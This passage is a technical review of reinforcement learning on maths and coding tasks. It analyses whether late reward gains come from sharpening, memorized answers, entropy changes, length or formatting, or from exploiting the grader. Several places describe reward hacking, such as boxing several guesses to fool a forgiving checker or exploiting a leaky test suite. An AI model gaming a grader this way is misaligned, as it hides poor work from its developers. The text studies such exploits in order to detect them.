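In a group with seven passes and one failure, GRPO gives the failure a negative advantage more than two and a half times as large as that of a failure in an evenly split group. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation give each pass +0.35 and the failure −2.47.) The positive advantages in that group still sum to two-thirds of those in the even group. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, they would sum to 44%.

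Groups that contain a failure become rarer as the policy improves, so the pressure fades. Averaged over all groups of eight, a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time exerts about a quarter of the pressure of one that it solves half the time. A problem that it solves 99% of the time exerts about 6%. But a run returns to each problem many times. Over twenty passes with eight rollouts each, a policy with a steady 95% success rate would still fail about eight of its 160 attempts at each problem.

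### What the later epochs added in one maths run

The clearest measured example of a residual gain is a run by Chen and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, for 20 epochs (passes over the training set) on MATH, a collection of about 7,500 competition problems. Over the last fifteen epochs, training success climbed to 77% while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed flat. Over the whole run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. By the end, most of the training budget was going to problems on which the model had little room to improve.

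The researchers call such an update overtraining with respect to a particular measure if the problem's contribution to that measure has already saturated. They also tracked two harder benchmarks of unfamiliar problems, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on the two rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

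For pass@256, overtraining starts almost at once. If the policy solves a problem in one of eight rollouts and its true success rate is also one in eight, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about one part in 10^15. Making the policy more reliable on that problem can raise the measure only negligibly. Because a single success may be luck and the true rate may be much lower, the researchers also calculated the expected benefit of an update with the success rate left uncertain. About 97% of the remaining benefit for pass@256 still came from problems with no successes in eight rollouts.

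The fall in pass@256 on problems outside the training set fits Fan and colleagues' account of how over-sharpening spreads. The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that favours one method on a practised problem also favours it on related problems, and makes methods that did not appear in the group less likely.

The verifier's design makes exploitation an unlikely source of the eight-point gain. It put the final boxed answer from each response into a standard form and compared it with the answer key. If accepted wrong answers had supplied the whole gain, they would have made up at least one in nine accepted responses by the end, and each would have needed a wrong final answer that still matched the key. However, Chen and colleagues report no audit of the verifier, so they do not show directly that the additional accepted responses were sound. A comparison of answers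 can easily pass a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and only an audit of the reasoning would find those cases.

The run shows that a residual gain of eight points can arise when the grader has hardly anything to exploit, but for the same reason it is limited evidence about other runs. In a coding run with a leaky test suite, the late gain could be split quite differently between consistency and exploitation.

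Part of the gain may also come from how responses present their answers. When the researchers counted a response as correct if any of its boxed expressions matched the key, scores rose for the base model on every benchmark and for trained models too. Some responses had therefore been marked wrong only because of where the correct answer appeared. The researchers do not say how much this contributed to the gain after epoch 5.

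The training algorithm probably affected the result too. The final pass@256 of 70.6% equals the average of the paper's REINFORCE scores, which suggests that this run used REINFORCE. The paper's implementation compares each reward with a running average over training, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's mean. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a success rate of 77%, the running average is about 0.54, so a correct response has an advantage of about +0.46 even when all eight rollouts in its group are correct. Under GRPO, its advantage would be zero. The measured loss of pass@256 may therefore overstate what GRPO would have caused over the same fifteen epochs, although the paper's GRPO model also ended below the base model in pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested.

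A third method, which gives correct rollouts less weight than incorrect ones, did better late in training. Between epochs 5 and 20, its pass@1 rose from 74.0% to 76.5% on MATH-500, from 36.3% to 38.5% on OlympiadBench and from 36.0% to 38.9% on MinervaMath. Pass@256 fell on all three. Greater consistency late in a run can evidently carry over to new problems, and when it stops doing so depends on the algorithm. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

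### Memorized training problems

A policy can also raise its reward by memorizing the answers to problems it has trained on. These answers are correct, so memorizing them doesn't exploit the grader, but it also doesn't make the policy better at other problems.

Rahman and colleagues found signs of memorization when they trained Qwen and Llama models on only eight problems. In mathematics, the reward for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated by step 55, while the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took until step 302. By saturation, the Llama model had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 and the Qwen model 29.7. The researchers then had a language model judge whether the reasoning in correct responses supported the final answer. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning did so much less often, and they concluded that many of its correct answers were memorized.

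They also trained on 2,048 problems after replacing some of the correct answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Llama's reward curve on mathematics looked almost the same at every level of corruption, up to 90% of the problems, so it learned the false answers about as easily as the true ones. Its benchmark scores did suffer once half the answers were wrong. By the definitions used so far, these responses are accepted errors and raise f, but the policy was learning the answers in the key, not gaming the grader.

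The one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues includes a smaller example of this. The problem concerns wind pressure on a sail, and its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The answer key lists 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in only 6.3%. Training accuracy could approach 100% only if the model switched from the more accurate answer to the key's incorrectly rounded one. This did no visible harm on MATH-500, where the best score was 74.8% with 12.8 as the key and 73.4% with 12.7.

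Much later in the same run, by step 1,860, the policy's responses to the practised problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages, and could still pass. Its MATH-500 responses remained readable, and 74% of them were correct. This deterioration began only after about 1,400 steps with 1,024 samples each, or more than 1.4 million attempts at one problem. An ordinary run that makes 160 attempts at each problem is unlikely to get that far.

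*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One was ordinary GRPO. The other stopped every ten steps, reduced each matrix of accumulated weight changes to its largest component, and continued from there. Ordinary GRPO earned clearly higher training rewards, but the two versions differed only marginally on test puzzles. The researchers infer that much of the discarded change had raised reward on the training set without improving the general skill, which they call implicit reward overfitting.

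The inference is plausible but uncertain, because resetting the weights every ten steps disturbs training, which could have held down the reward. Scores on a safety benchmark also dropped markedly without the discarded components, so those components did something useful.

### When reward saturates before skill does

If reward and held-out accuracy both rise because the policy is getting better at the task, they should rise together, and accuracy should improve little after the reward levels off. Rahman and colleagues' runs with eight training problems mostly fit that expectation. In the table, the gain before saturation is the benchmark score at the saturation step minus the score at the start of training. The gain after saturation is the best later score minus the score at the saturation step.

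| Model | Training tasks | Saturation step | Benchmark | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maths | 302 | MATH-500 | +29.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths | 170 | MATH-500 | +32.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths | 55 | MATH-500 | +10.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | Quantum Lock | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | Quantum Lock | +10.1 | +7.1 |

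The last column takes the best of all later scores, so noise between checkpoints tends to make it positive, and a gain of one or two points may mean no improvement. It also cannot be negative under the paper's definition, so the −1.9 must come from some other calculation. The graph puzzles are a real exception to the pattern. Llama's training reward was saturated by step 29, but its score on held-out puzzles of one type still rose another seven points.

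Wang and colleagues saw larger late improvements when they trained on a single problem. The run on the sail problem gained 3.4 points after saturation, and a run on a geometry problem gained 9.9 points on the average of six benchmarks between steps 500 and 2,000, all after training accuracy had saturated. The grader can have contributed little by then, since almost every rollout passed. When the researchers removed the loss term that encourages varied output from the run on the sail problem, the average improved little after step 150. Restoring the term added 2.3 points, so the late improvement depended partly on a term unrelated to correctness.

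Together with the overtraining run, these results show that training reward and held-out accuracy can diverge in either direction even when the model isn't exploiting the grader, so a gap between them is weak evidence of exploitation by itself.

### Whether late training adds ability

If sharpening explains late gains, late training should make existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. This prediction is part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model any ability that its base model lacked. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared trained models with their base models. Training often improved pass@1, but pass@k at large k stayed the same or fell. Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned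 to find existing solutions more often.

Chen and colleagues reply that a falling average can hide new abilities. From three held-out benchmarks, they took 265 problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38. The epoch-20 model also failed every attempt at 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Most new solutions came early in the run, and losses accumulated later.

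The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. A problem that goes from no successes to one may have changed by chance, because if the policy's success rate stays the same, a single success is equally likely to fall in either set of 256 attempts. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the second set is about 3%. Only three of the 70 newly solved problems had five or more successes at epoch 2, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had that many under the base model. In a separate experiment, the researchers updated the policy only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, and pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that training can add solutions when it concentrates on problems the policy cannot yet solve, which ordinary late training does less and less.

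A second reply, from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, adds a teacher to the training. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on the teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then continued reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore go beyond the base model when a teacher supplies new solutions. The result for ordinary training matters more for late gains because it involved no teacher, and it suggests that the ordinary procedure barely changed the range of problems the models could solve.

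Mittal and colleagues used the same training procedure to compare a reward for correct answers with a reward based on the response's probability under the base model. The second is sharpening in its original sense, without a grader. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training on correctness ended at 66.9% on MATH-500. Training on probability reached 63.5% at its early-stopped checkpoint and then fell to 19.6%, because the most probable responses tend to be short. On harder competition problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the correctness reward was consistently better.

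The grader therefore adds information that the model's own confidence doesn't contain, which counts against the claim that training merely amplifies what the model already prefers. This is still consistent with sharpening in the broader sense, because the formula for π* also uses the grader's information and only reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce.

Pass@k is a coarse measure of what training removes, because a problem counts as solved whether the policy can find one solution or twenty. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown because a program can list every valid solution to a puzzle. This let them measure coverage, the share of those solutions that a policy finds in 320 attempts. Their check also cannot be exploited, since an expression counts only if it uses each number once and equals the target.

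| Run | Step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO | 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO | 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

GRPO descends from PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. In both runs, pass@1 on held-out puzzles rose while the range of solutions shrank. The PPO run first widened that range, from 9.7% coverage in the base model to 33.7% at step 50, though the base model rarely wrote answers in a valid format. Between steps 150 and 275, every measure fell, including pass@1, so late training narrowed the policy without making it more reliable on new puzzles.

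Zhou and Li then tested whether the policy had lost the ability to carry out the missing solutions or had only stopped starting them. They grouped solutions by their first number and first operation, then gave the final PPO policy that opening. For groups the policy rarely started on its own, this raised the rate of valid completions from 1.8% to 21.2%. The step-50 policy reached 11.3% when given the same kind of opening. The policy had therefore become better at finishing these solutions even as it started them less often.

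The narrowing was partly reversible. Blending some of the final policy's later layers with the weights from step 50 raised coverage by 37% with no loss of pass@1. At least some of the loss of variety was therefore unnecessary for the policy's accuracy, even though the two changed together during training.

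## Whether falling output entropy raises reward or only accompanies it

In most reinforcement learning runs on maths and code, entropy falls while reward rises. The fall in entropy may not have caused the rise in reward, because an update that makes rewarded responses more likely changes both, and entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated to reward. Falling entropy alone is therefore not enough to classify a late gain as ordinary sharpening.

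### What token entropy measures

At each position in a response, the policy gives every token a in its vocabulary a probability p(a). The entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(a)·ln p(a)

If the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673. At 95% and 5% it is 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199.

At most positions in a response, one token has nearly all the probability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The model's top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The average entropy in a training log therefore depends mostly on the few positions where several tokens are plausible.

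Responses can also vary a lot when average entropy per token is near zero. A 500-token response with an average entropy of 0.02 nats per token has a total entropy of 10 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 22,000 equally likely responses. So reward can still change considerably after the entropy curve looks flat.

Whether falling entropy raises reward depends on which answer the policy settles on. Suppose a problem depends on one choice between two tokens, and training moves their probabilities from 60/40 to 95/5. Mean reward rises from 0.60 to 0.95 if the likelier token leads to the correct answer, and falls from 0.40 to 0.05 if it leads to a wrong one. Entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.199 nats in both cases. Across many such problems, mean reward rises by 0.14 if the likelier answer is correct on 70% of them, and falls by 0.14 if it is correct on only 30%.

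Training with a grader that has the correct answers can make the correct token more likely even when that token starts out less likely. A policy that goes from 5% to 95% correct gains 90 points of reward with no net change in entropy, which rises from 0.199 to 0.693 at 50% correct and then falls back to 0.199.

### An exponential law for accuracy and entropy

The best-known claim about the relationship comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They found that runs follow

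R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy on validation problems, H is average token entropy on the training prompts, and a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. At zero entropy exp(H) equals 1, so the law puts a ceiling of b − a on accuracy.

The law was fitted to 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. The tasks were maths and coding, and the runs used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. A curve with only two constants fitted more than 200 points. For one 7-billion-parameter model, three training algorithms produced the same curve. In the Qwen2.5 family, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding.

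Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, rising to 94% and 93% by update 800. Cui and colleagues describe this as the policy trading entropy for reward and argue that performance stalls once the entropy runs out.

The R in the law is validation accuracy, although the literature often calls it reward. A residual gain begins only after held-out accuracy has levelled off, so the law doesn't describe it. Under the law, a drop in entropy from 0.673 to 0.199 adds 0.74a to accuracy, and removing all the remaining entropy adds only another 0.22a. If training reward keeps rising when entropy is close to zero and validation accuracy is flat, something other than falling entropy must explain the rise.

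The fit also can't establish cause, because the researchers observed entropy in these runs without setting it independently. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off. A common cause, such as the accumulated effect of the updates, could produce the same close fit and accurate forecasts.

Their own derivation points to a common cause. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, one step of policy-gradient training with learning rate η changes entropy at a given position by approximately

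ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(ln π(a), π(a)·A(a))

where π(a) is the token's probability, A(a) is its advantage and Cov is the covariance across tokens. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantages, and it rises when a rare token has a high advantage. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed very similar paths, and covariance stayed positive throughout. So the update that makes a good, likely token more likely raises reward and lowers entropy together.

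This leaves two causal claims to test: that accuracy can improve only if entropy falls, and that low entropy causes the plateau by stopping the policy from trying anything new. Cui and colleagues don't claim their law is universal, and they note that other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models and training data.

### Experiments that raise or hold entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the first claim by counteracting drops in entropy. Before training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, they measured its response entropy on 1,000 training prompts and used that value as a floor. Whenever entropy fell below the floor during training, they added a bonus for higher entropy to the training objective. The bonus grew while entropy stayed below the floor and shrank once it recovered.

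Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising. Accuracy ended higher than in a run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

This shows that accuracy can improve without a lasting fall in average entropy. The result is consistent with the fit by Cui and colleagues, which covers only runs without such a bonus. The higher entropy may not have caused the better result, because the bonus also changes the update in other ways. The policy may also have narrowed in places, since it could become more certain at the steps that decide the answer and more varied in its wording, with no change in the average.

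Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy during training. If the model strictly traded entropy for accuracy, the correlations would be near −1. Although the model had trained only on maths, the correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, compared with +0.42 on AIME 2024, +0.09 on MATH-500 and −0.15 on MinervaMath, which are all maths benchmarks.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* by training Qwen3-8B three times. One run used ordinary GRPO, another added an entropy bonus to the training objective, and the third added one to each response's reward. After 500 steps they removed both bonuses, and all three runs continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500.

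Both bonuses raised entropy while they were active. Once they ended, both runs returned to the baseline's path, lagging slightly behind it at first, and neither finished with better accuracy. A temporary rise in entropy was therefore not enough to raise the plateau. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out a causal role for entropy under other interventions. A bonus that ends halfway can't show what a permanent one would do, so the result is compatible with that of Jin and colleagues, who kept their bonus on throughout.

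Jia and colleagues also object that the usual account of entropy collapse relies on averages over many runs, which can make a weak trend look strong. The objection applies to the overview by Cui and colleagues but not to their law, which they fitted to each model separately.

The paper's main proposal, reward budgeting, provides a different kind of evidence. It gives each prompt a fixed total reward and divides it among the correct rollouts. If one of eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is +0.88, but if seven are correct, each gets only +0.02. The one failure in the second group gets −0.13, compared with −2.65 under GRPO. Updates therefore become much smaller as the policy masters a prompt. Average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks rose from 59.87% to 66.53%, while entropy was generally lower than without budgeting.

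Lower entropy can thus accompany better accuracy even in a comparison between two training methods. The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper describes its scores as averages over eight responses per problem, yet every AIME score is a whole multiple of one-thirtieth, as if each problem had counted once. If so, a ten-point gain on AIME would mean three more problems solved.

Methods that control entropy more selectively have had mixed results. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which drops the update for a few tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov, which penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, reports their results for a 32-billion-parameter model (*Recipe*, 2025). Average accuracy was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov, and KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher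 than the level where GRPO plateaued. Jia and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen3-8B with DAPO, which already includes a measure against entropy collapse. DAPO averaged 61.94%, KL-Cov 61.11% and Clip-Cov 57.98%.

Neither comparison isolates entropy, because the methods also change which tokens the policy learns from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that in a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but undirected and accuracy fluctuated.

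### How clipping moves entropy

Optimizer settings also affect the entropy curve. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first update the policy differs from the one that generated them. To limit this drift, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one. With the common threshold of 0.2, it stops reinforcing a token whose probability has risen by more than 20% and stops penalizing one whose probability has fallen by more than 20%. Park and colleagues call the upper limit clip-high and the lower limit clip-low.

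The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token's probability can't rise by 20% from 90%, because it would exceed 100%, so the upper limit never restrains that token. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. Clip-high therefore limits how far the probabilities of rewarded rare tokens can rise, which lowers entropy compared with an unclipped update. Clip-low limits how far penalties can reduce the probabilities of rare tokens, which raises entropy. Park and colleagues prove both effects for simplified updates, assuming that one token holds most of the probability at each position.

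They then trained models with random rewards. These rewards don't depend on the response, so no change in the policy can raise their expected value. Without clipping, their effects on entropy cancel out on average. With both clipping thresholds at 0.2, clip-high had a larger effect than clip-low, and entropy fell. Random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Entropy can therefore fall steadily even when the policy has nothing to learn from the reward.

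The researchers also isolated the effect of clipping on a single update. They made one update with true rewards, copied the model and the optimizer's full state, and changed only the clipping rule for the next update. Clip-low raised entropy and clip-high lowered it, whether or not the other limit was active.

True rewards also affect entropy. With only the lower clipping limit in place, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under true ones. An ordinary entropy curve combines the effects of reward and clipping, and they can't be separated from the curve alone.

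Adjusting the clipping thresholds is also a way to test how entropy affects accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 on four maths benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, but average accuracy per sample rose only from 38.0% to 38.2%. Across 15 combinations of thresholds on a smaller model, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with accuracy per sample. With a reliable pass/fail grader, mean reward corresponds to accuracy per sample, so these runs are little evidence that changing entropy alone changes reward.

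More extreme settings harm performance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that a lower threshold of 0.1 made entropy rise throughout training, while thresholds of 0.2 or more quickly drove it towards zero. Maths performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. A policy that is too random rarely produces useful reasoning to learn from.

Jin and colleagues also compared one, two and four updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster with the default thresholds and rise faster with a higher upper threshold. They also raised training reward, but average accuracy on maths benchmarks improved by less than 1% and average pass@64 fell. Jin and colleagues suspect overfitting. An optimizer setting can therefore widen the gap between training reward and held-out accuracy without any change to the grader.

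### Confidence as the reward

A more direct test is to reward the policy for being certain. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used negative average token entropy as the only reward, with no answer key, and reported better reasoning.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that such gains don't last. In its main experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered each problem several times and was rewarded for answers that agreed with the majority. At first the model matched or beat one trained with correct answers on three maths benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Entropy fell faster than in training with correct answers.

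This rise and fall appeared across five kinds of confidence reward. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. The collapse tended to produce very short answers when the reward was the probability of the whole response, and often produced repetitive padding when the reward was low entropy. Repeated tokens are easy to predict, so they lower the average entropy per token without making the policy more certain of its answer.

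He et al. explain the pattern with the same reweighting that produces sharpening under a grader, except that it raises the probability of the majority answer instead of the accepted one. If the majority answer to a prompt stays the same, repeated updates move nearly all the probability onto it, whether it is right or wrong.

They also trained separately on each of 25 maths problems, using low entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, training changed whether its top answer was correct, and at least one went from correct to wrong. Training on a problem the model got wrong sometimes still improved its performance on unfamiliar ones, so the effect on one problem doesn't determine the effect on the rest.

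With majority voting as the reward, the model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The researchers suggest that a small training set changes the policy's behaviour only locally. With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward approached its maximum while reward based on the true answers stayed high.

These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of lower entropy, although the rewards also changed the length and content of responses. Lowering entropy can raise accuracy for a while if the model already tends to favour correct answers. Accuracy later declines under a confidence reward, but that result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary training, where a grader that checks responses against known answers still rewards correct ones.

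### Entropy on practised prompts

If late training mostly makes the policy more certain about problems it has practised, entropy should fall furthest on those problems. The available evidence supports a weaker version of this. Jin and colleagues trained only on maths and found that entropy fell on both maths prompts and prompts from other fields, but more on the maths prompts. Cui and colleagues found that covariance was higher on easier prompts, where the policy was already accurate, so by their formula entropy should fall faster on those prompts.

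Jin and colleagues trained on subsets of equal size, some chosen at random and some by a clustering method that they expected to give less variety. The less varied subsets nearly always led to lower entropy, and so did smaller subsets. Yet training on about 600 problems produced roughly the same performance as training on the full set of 17,000, so low entropy after training on few problems doesn't prove that the model has only memorized them.

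None of these comparisons separates practised prompts from new ones of the same kind. A model that has become better at maths in general would also be more certain on maths prompts than on others. To find evidence of memorization, an engineer would need to compare practised problems with unseen problems of similar difficulty from the same source. A much larger fall in entropy on the practised ones would suggest the policy had learned those particular problems. It wouldn't show that the policy's answers were correct, since a model can memorize a wrong answer key and become just as certain.

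### What an entropy drop says about exploits

Entropy depends only on how probability is divided, not on which response has which share. Suppose a policy starts with correct responses at 50%, one exploit at 10% and one rejected response at 40%, and treat each as a single option. The entropy is 0.94. If training moves the policy to 96% correct, with the others at 2% each, entropy falls to 0.20 and mean reward rises to 0.98. If the exploit reaches 96% instead, with the others at 2% each, entropy and reward end at the same values.

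In the majority-vote runs, rollouts could earn reward by agreeing with each other even when they were wrong, and entropy fell faster than with a reliable grader. Clipping and the number of updates per batch also affect how fast entropy falls, so a fast fall is not a dependable sign of exploitation.

When an exploit is new, entropy might instead rise briefly before the policy settles on the exploit, because rewarding a rare token raises entropy under the covariance formula. A newly discovered correct method would have the same effect. Either rise could be too small to see in a log that averages over thousands of prompts.

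A policy's confidence in a response is also not very informative after training, because a policy that has settled on an exploit can appear as confident as one that has mastered the task. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the difference between them, and that the effect was stronger when they pushed entropy down.

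## How length and formatting changes raise reward

Average response length and reward often move together during training. Length affects reward directly when responses stop hitting the token limit, or when a learned grader gives longer answers higher scores. Length can also drift because of how the training loss weights long and short responses, without affecting reward. Formatting changes raise reward when the model starts putting correct answers where the checker looks for them.

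### Finishing before the token limit

Every run sets a maximum number of tokens per response. A rollout that reaches the maximum stops mid-sentence, usually before giving an answer, and a pass/fail grader scores it 0. Suppose the limit cuts off 4% of rollouts and 80% of those would have ended in a correct answer. If the policy learns to finish them all in time with the same answers, reward rises by 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032, or 3.2 points. In the earlier accounting, this is a rise in a, the share of correct responses that the grader accepts. GRPO can teach the policy to finish in time without an explicit length rule, because finished correct rollouts score higher than cut-off ones in the same group.

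The 80% may be too high. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier observation that most overlong responses are wrong or repeat themselves endlessly. If only 20% of the cut-off rollouts would have reached a right answer, letting them finish would add just 0.8 points. The share is probably higher under a tight length limit, which interrupts sound solutions as well as the endless loops that a loose limit mostly stops.

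To measure the effect of a tight token limit, Mu and colleagues took two models that already wrote long chains of reasoning and trained them on about 40,000 maths problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They tested the models under that limit and under one of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the models' accuracy on two sets of competition problems before and after training.

| Model | Benchmark | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
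|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 39.3% → 51.7% | 55.3% → 54.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | AMC 2023 | 69.8% → 84.3% | 82.7% → 84.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 19.2% → 32.0% | 28.8% → 36.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | AMC 2023 | 52.3% → 68.1% | 62.7% → 71.1% |

On AIME, the larger model gained 12.4 points under the length limit used in training but nothing under a limit long enough for it to finish, so its gain came from finishing sooner. The smaller model improved under both limits and kept about three-fifths of its AIME gain under the longer one.

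An engineer who trains with a limit of 8,192 tokens and evaluates with a limit of 32,768 could therefore see reward rise while held-out accuracy stays flat. Held-out accuracy would rise too if the evaluation used the training limit, but the different limits make the reward increase look like a residual gain.

Learning to finish sooner can also reduce a model's ability. In one variant, the researchers updated the larger model only on its correct rollouts. Its AIME score under the training limit rose from 39.3% to 47.9%, but its score with room to finish fell from 55.3% to 49.2%. A shorter honest attempt isn't an exploit, but here the model improved under the conditions that set its reward while getting worse at solving the problems.

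### Length penalties and answer formats

Some developers put length into the reward itself. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for following the required format, then add a term that is zero or negative:

min{0, 0.3 × (L_max − L_buffer − |y|) / L_buffer}

Here |y| is the length of the response, L_max is the token limit and L_buffer is the width of the penalized zone below it. For text models, L_max is 32,768 and L_buffer is 4,096. Responses of up to 28,672 tokens therefore incur no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows steadily to 0.3 at the limit. If a tenth of rollouts run to the limit and training brings them all below 28,672 tokens, mean reward rises by 0.03 even if none of them becomes correct. Separate plots of the three reward terms can show which one produced a rise, which a plot of total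 reward can't.

A reward for brevity also gives the policy something to learn on problems it has mastered. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular datasets. Only 46.9% of problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both correct and incorrect responses, and the responses to all the other problems had zero advantage. When all eight responses were correct, they added a score based on relative length, and the model reasoned more efficiently without losing overall performance.

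Formatting affects reward because a checker that expects the answer in a box or after a tag may reject a right answer written elsewhere. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the expected format can lower a model's starting score. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths benchmarks with different templates (the fixed text around each question). The model averaged 33.1% with no template but only 7.9% with one that asks for the reasoning and the answer inside tags.

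After reinforcement learning on suitable questions, the model scored about 40% with any of the templates. This is about 32 points above its initial score with the tagged template, but only about 7 points above its initial score without a template. Most of the apparent improvement therefore recovered ability that the tagged template had suppressed. Parsing failures account for an unknown part of that suppression, because an unsuitable template can also disrupt a model's reasoning or lead it to continue the question instead of answering it.

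### How early format errors disappear

Formatting can't explain much of a late gain if the policy has already fixed most of its format errors. Suppose formatting causes the checker to miss a right answer in 5% of rollouts at step 10 and in 0.2% at step 100. Better formatting could then add at most 0.2 percentage points after step 100.

Mostly indirect evidence suggests that policies fix most format errors early in training. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a GRPO checkpoint from step 100 as the reference point for comparing response lengths on school maths problems, because its outputs were already standardized enough for automatic scoring. Other comparisons in the paper use models from step 2,500, which suggests that the policy had learned the format in the first few per cent of training.

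In an online write-up of experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, Wu (2025) reports that scores levelled off before step 30 of 93 with each of three training algorithms. Wu also sorted responses by whether the boxed answer was missing, wrong or correct. Plotting the share of responses with no boxed answer over a run would show when reductions in that share stop adding to reward.

Some format errors survive training or return later. In Chen and colleagues' maths run, discussed earlier, trained models still lost marks for putting the answer in the wrong place. When Wang, Xu and colleagues tested a deliberately misspecified reward, 0.875% of the GRPO model's outputs had format errors. Correcting these errors would add less than one point, even if all of those outputs contained a right answer.

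A more forgiving checker that accepts a response when any boxed expression matches the key would give credit for correct answers in the wrong place. But a policy trained with that checker could also exploit it, earning extra reward by boxing several guesses.

### The length bias in GRPO

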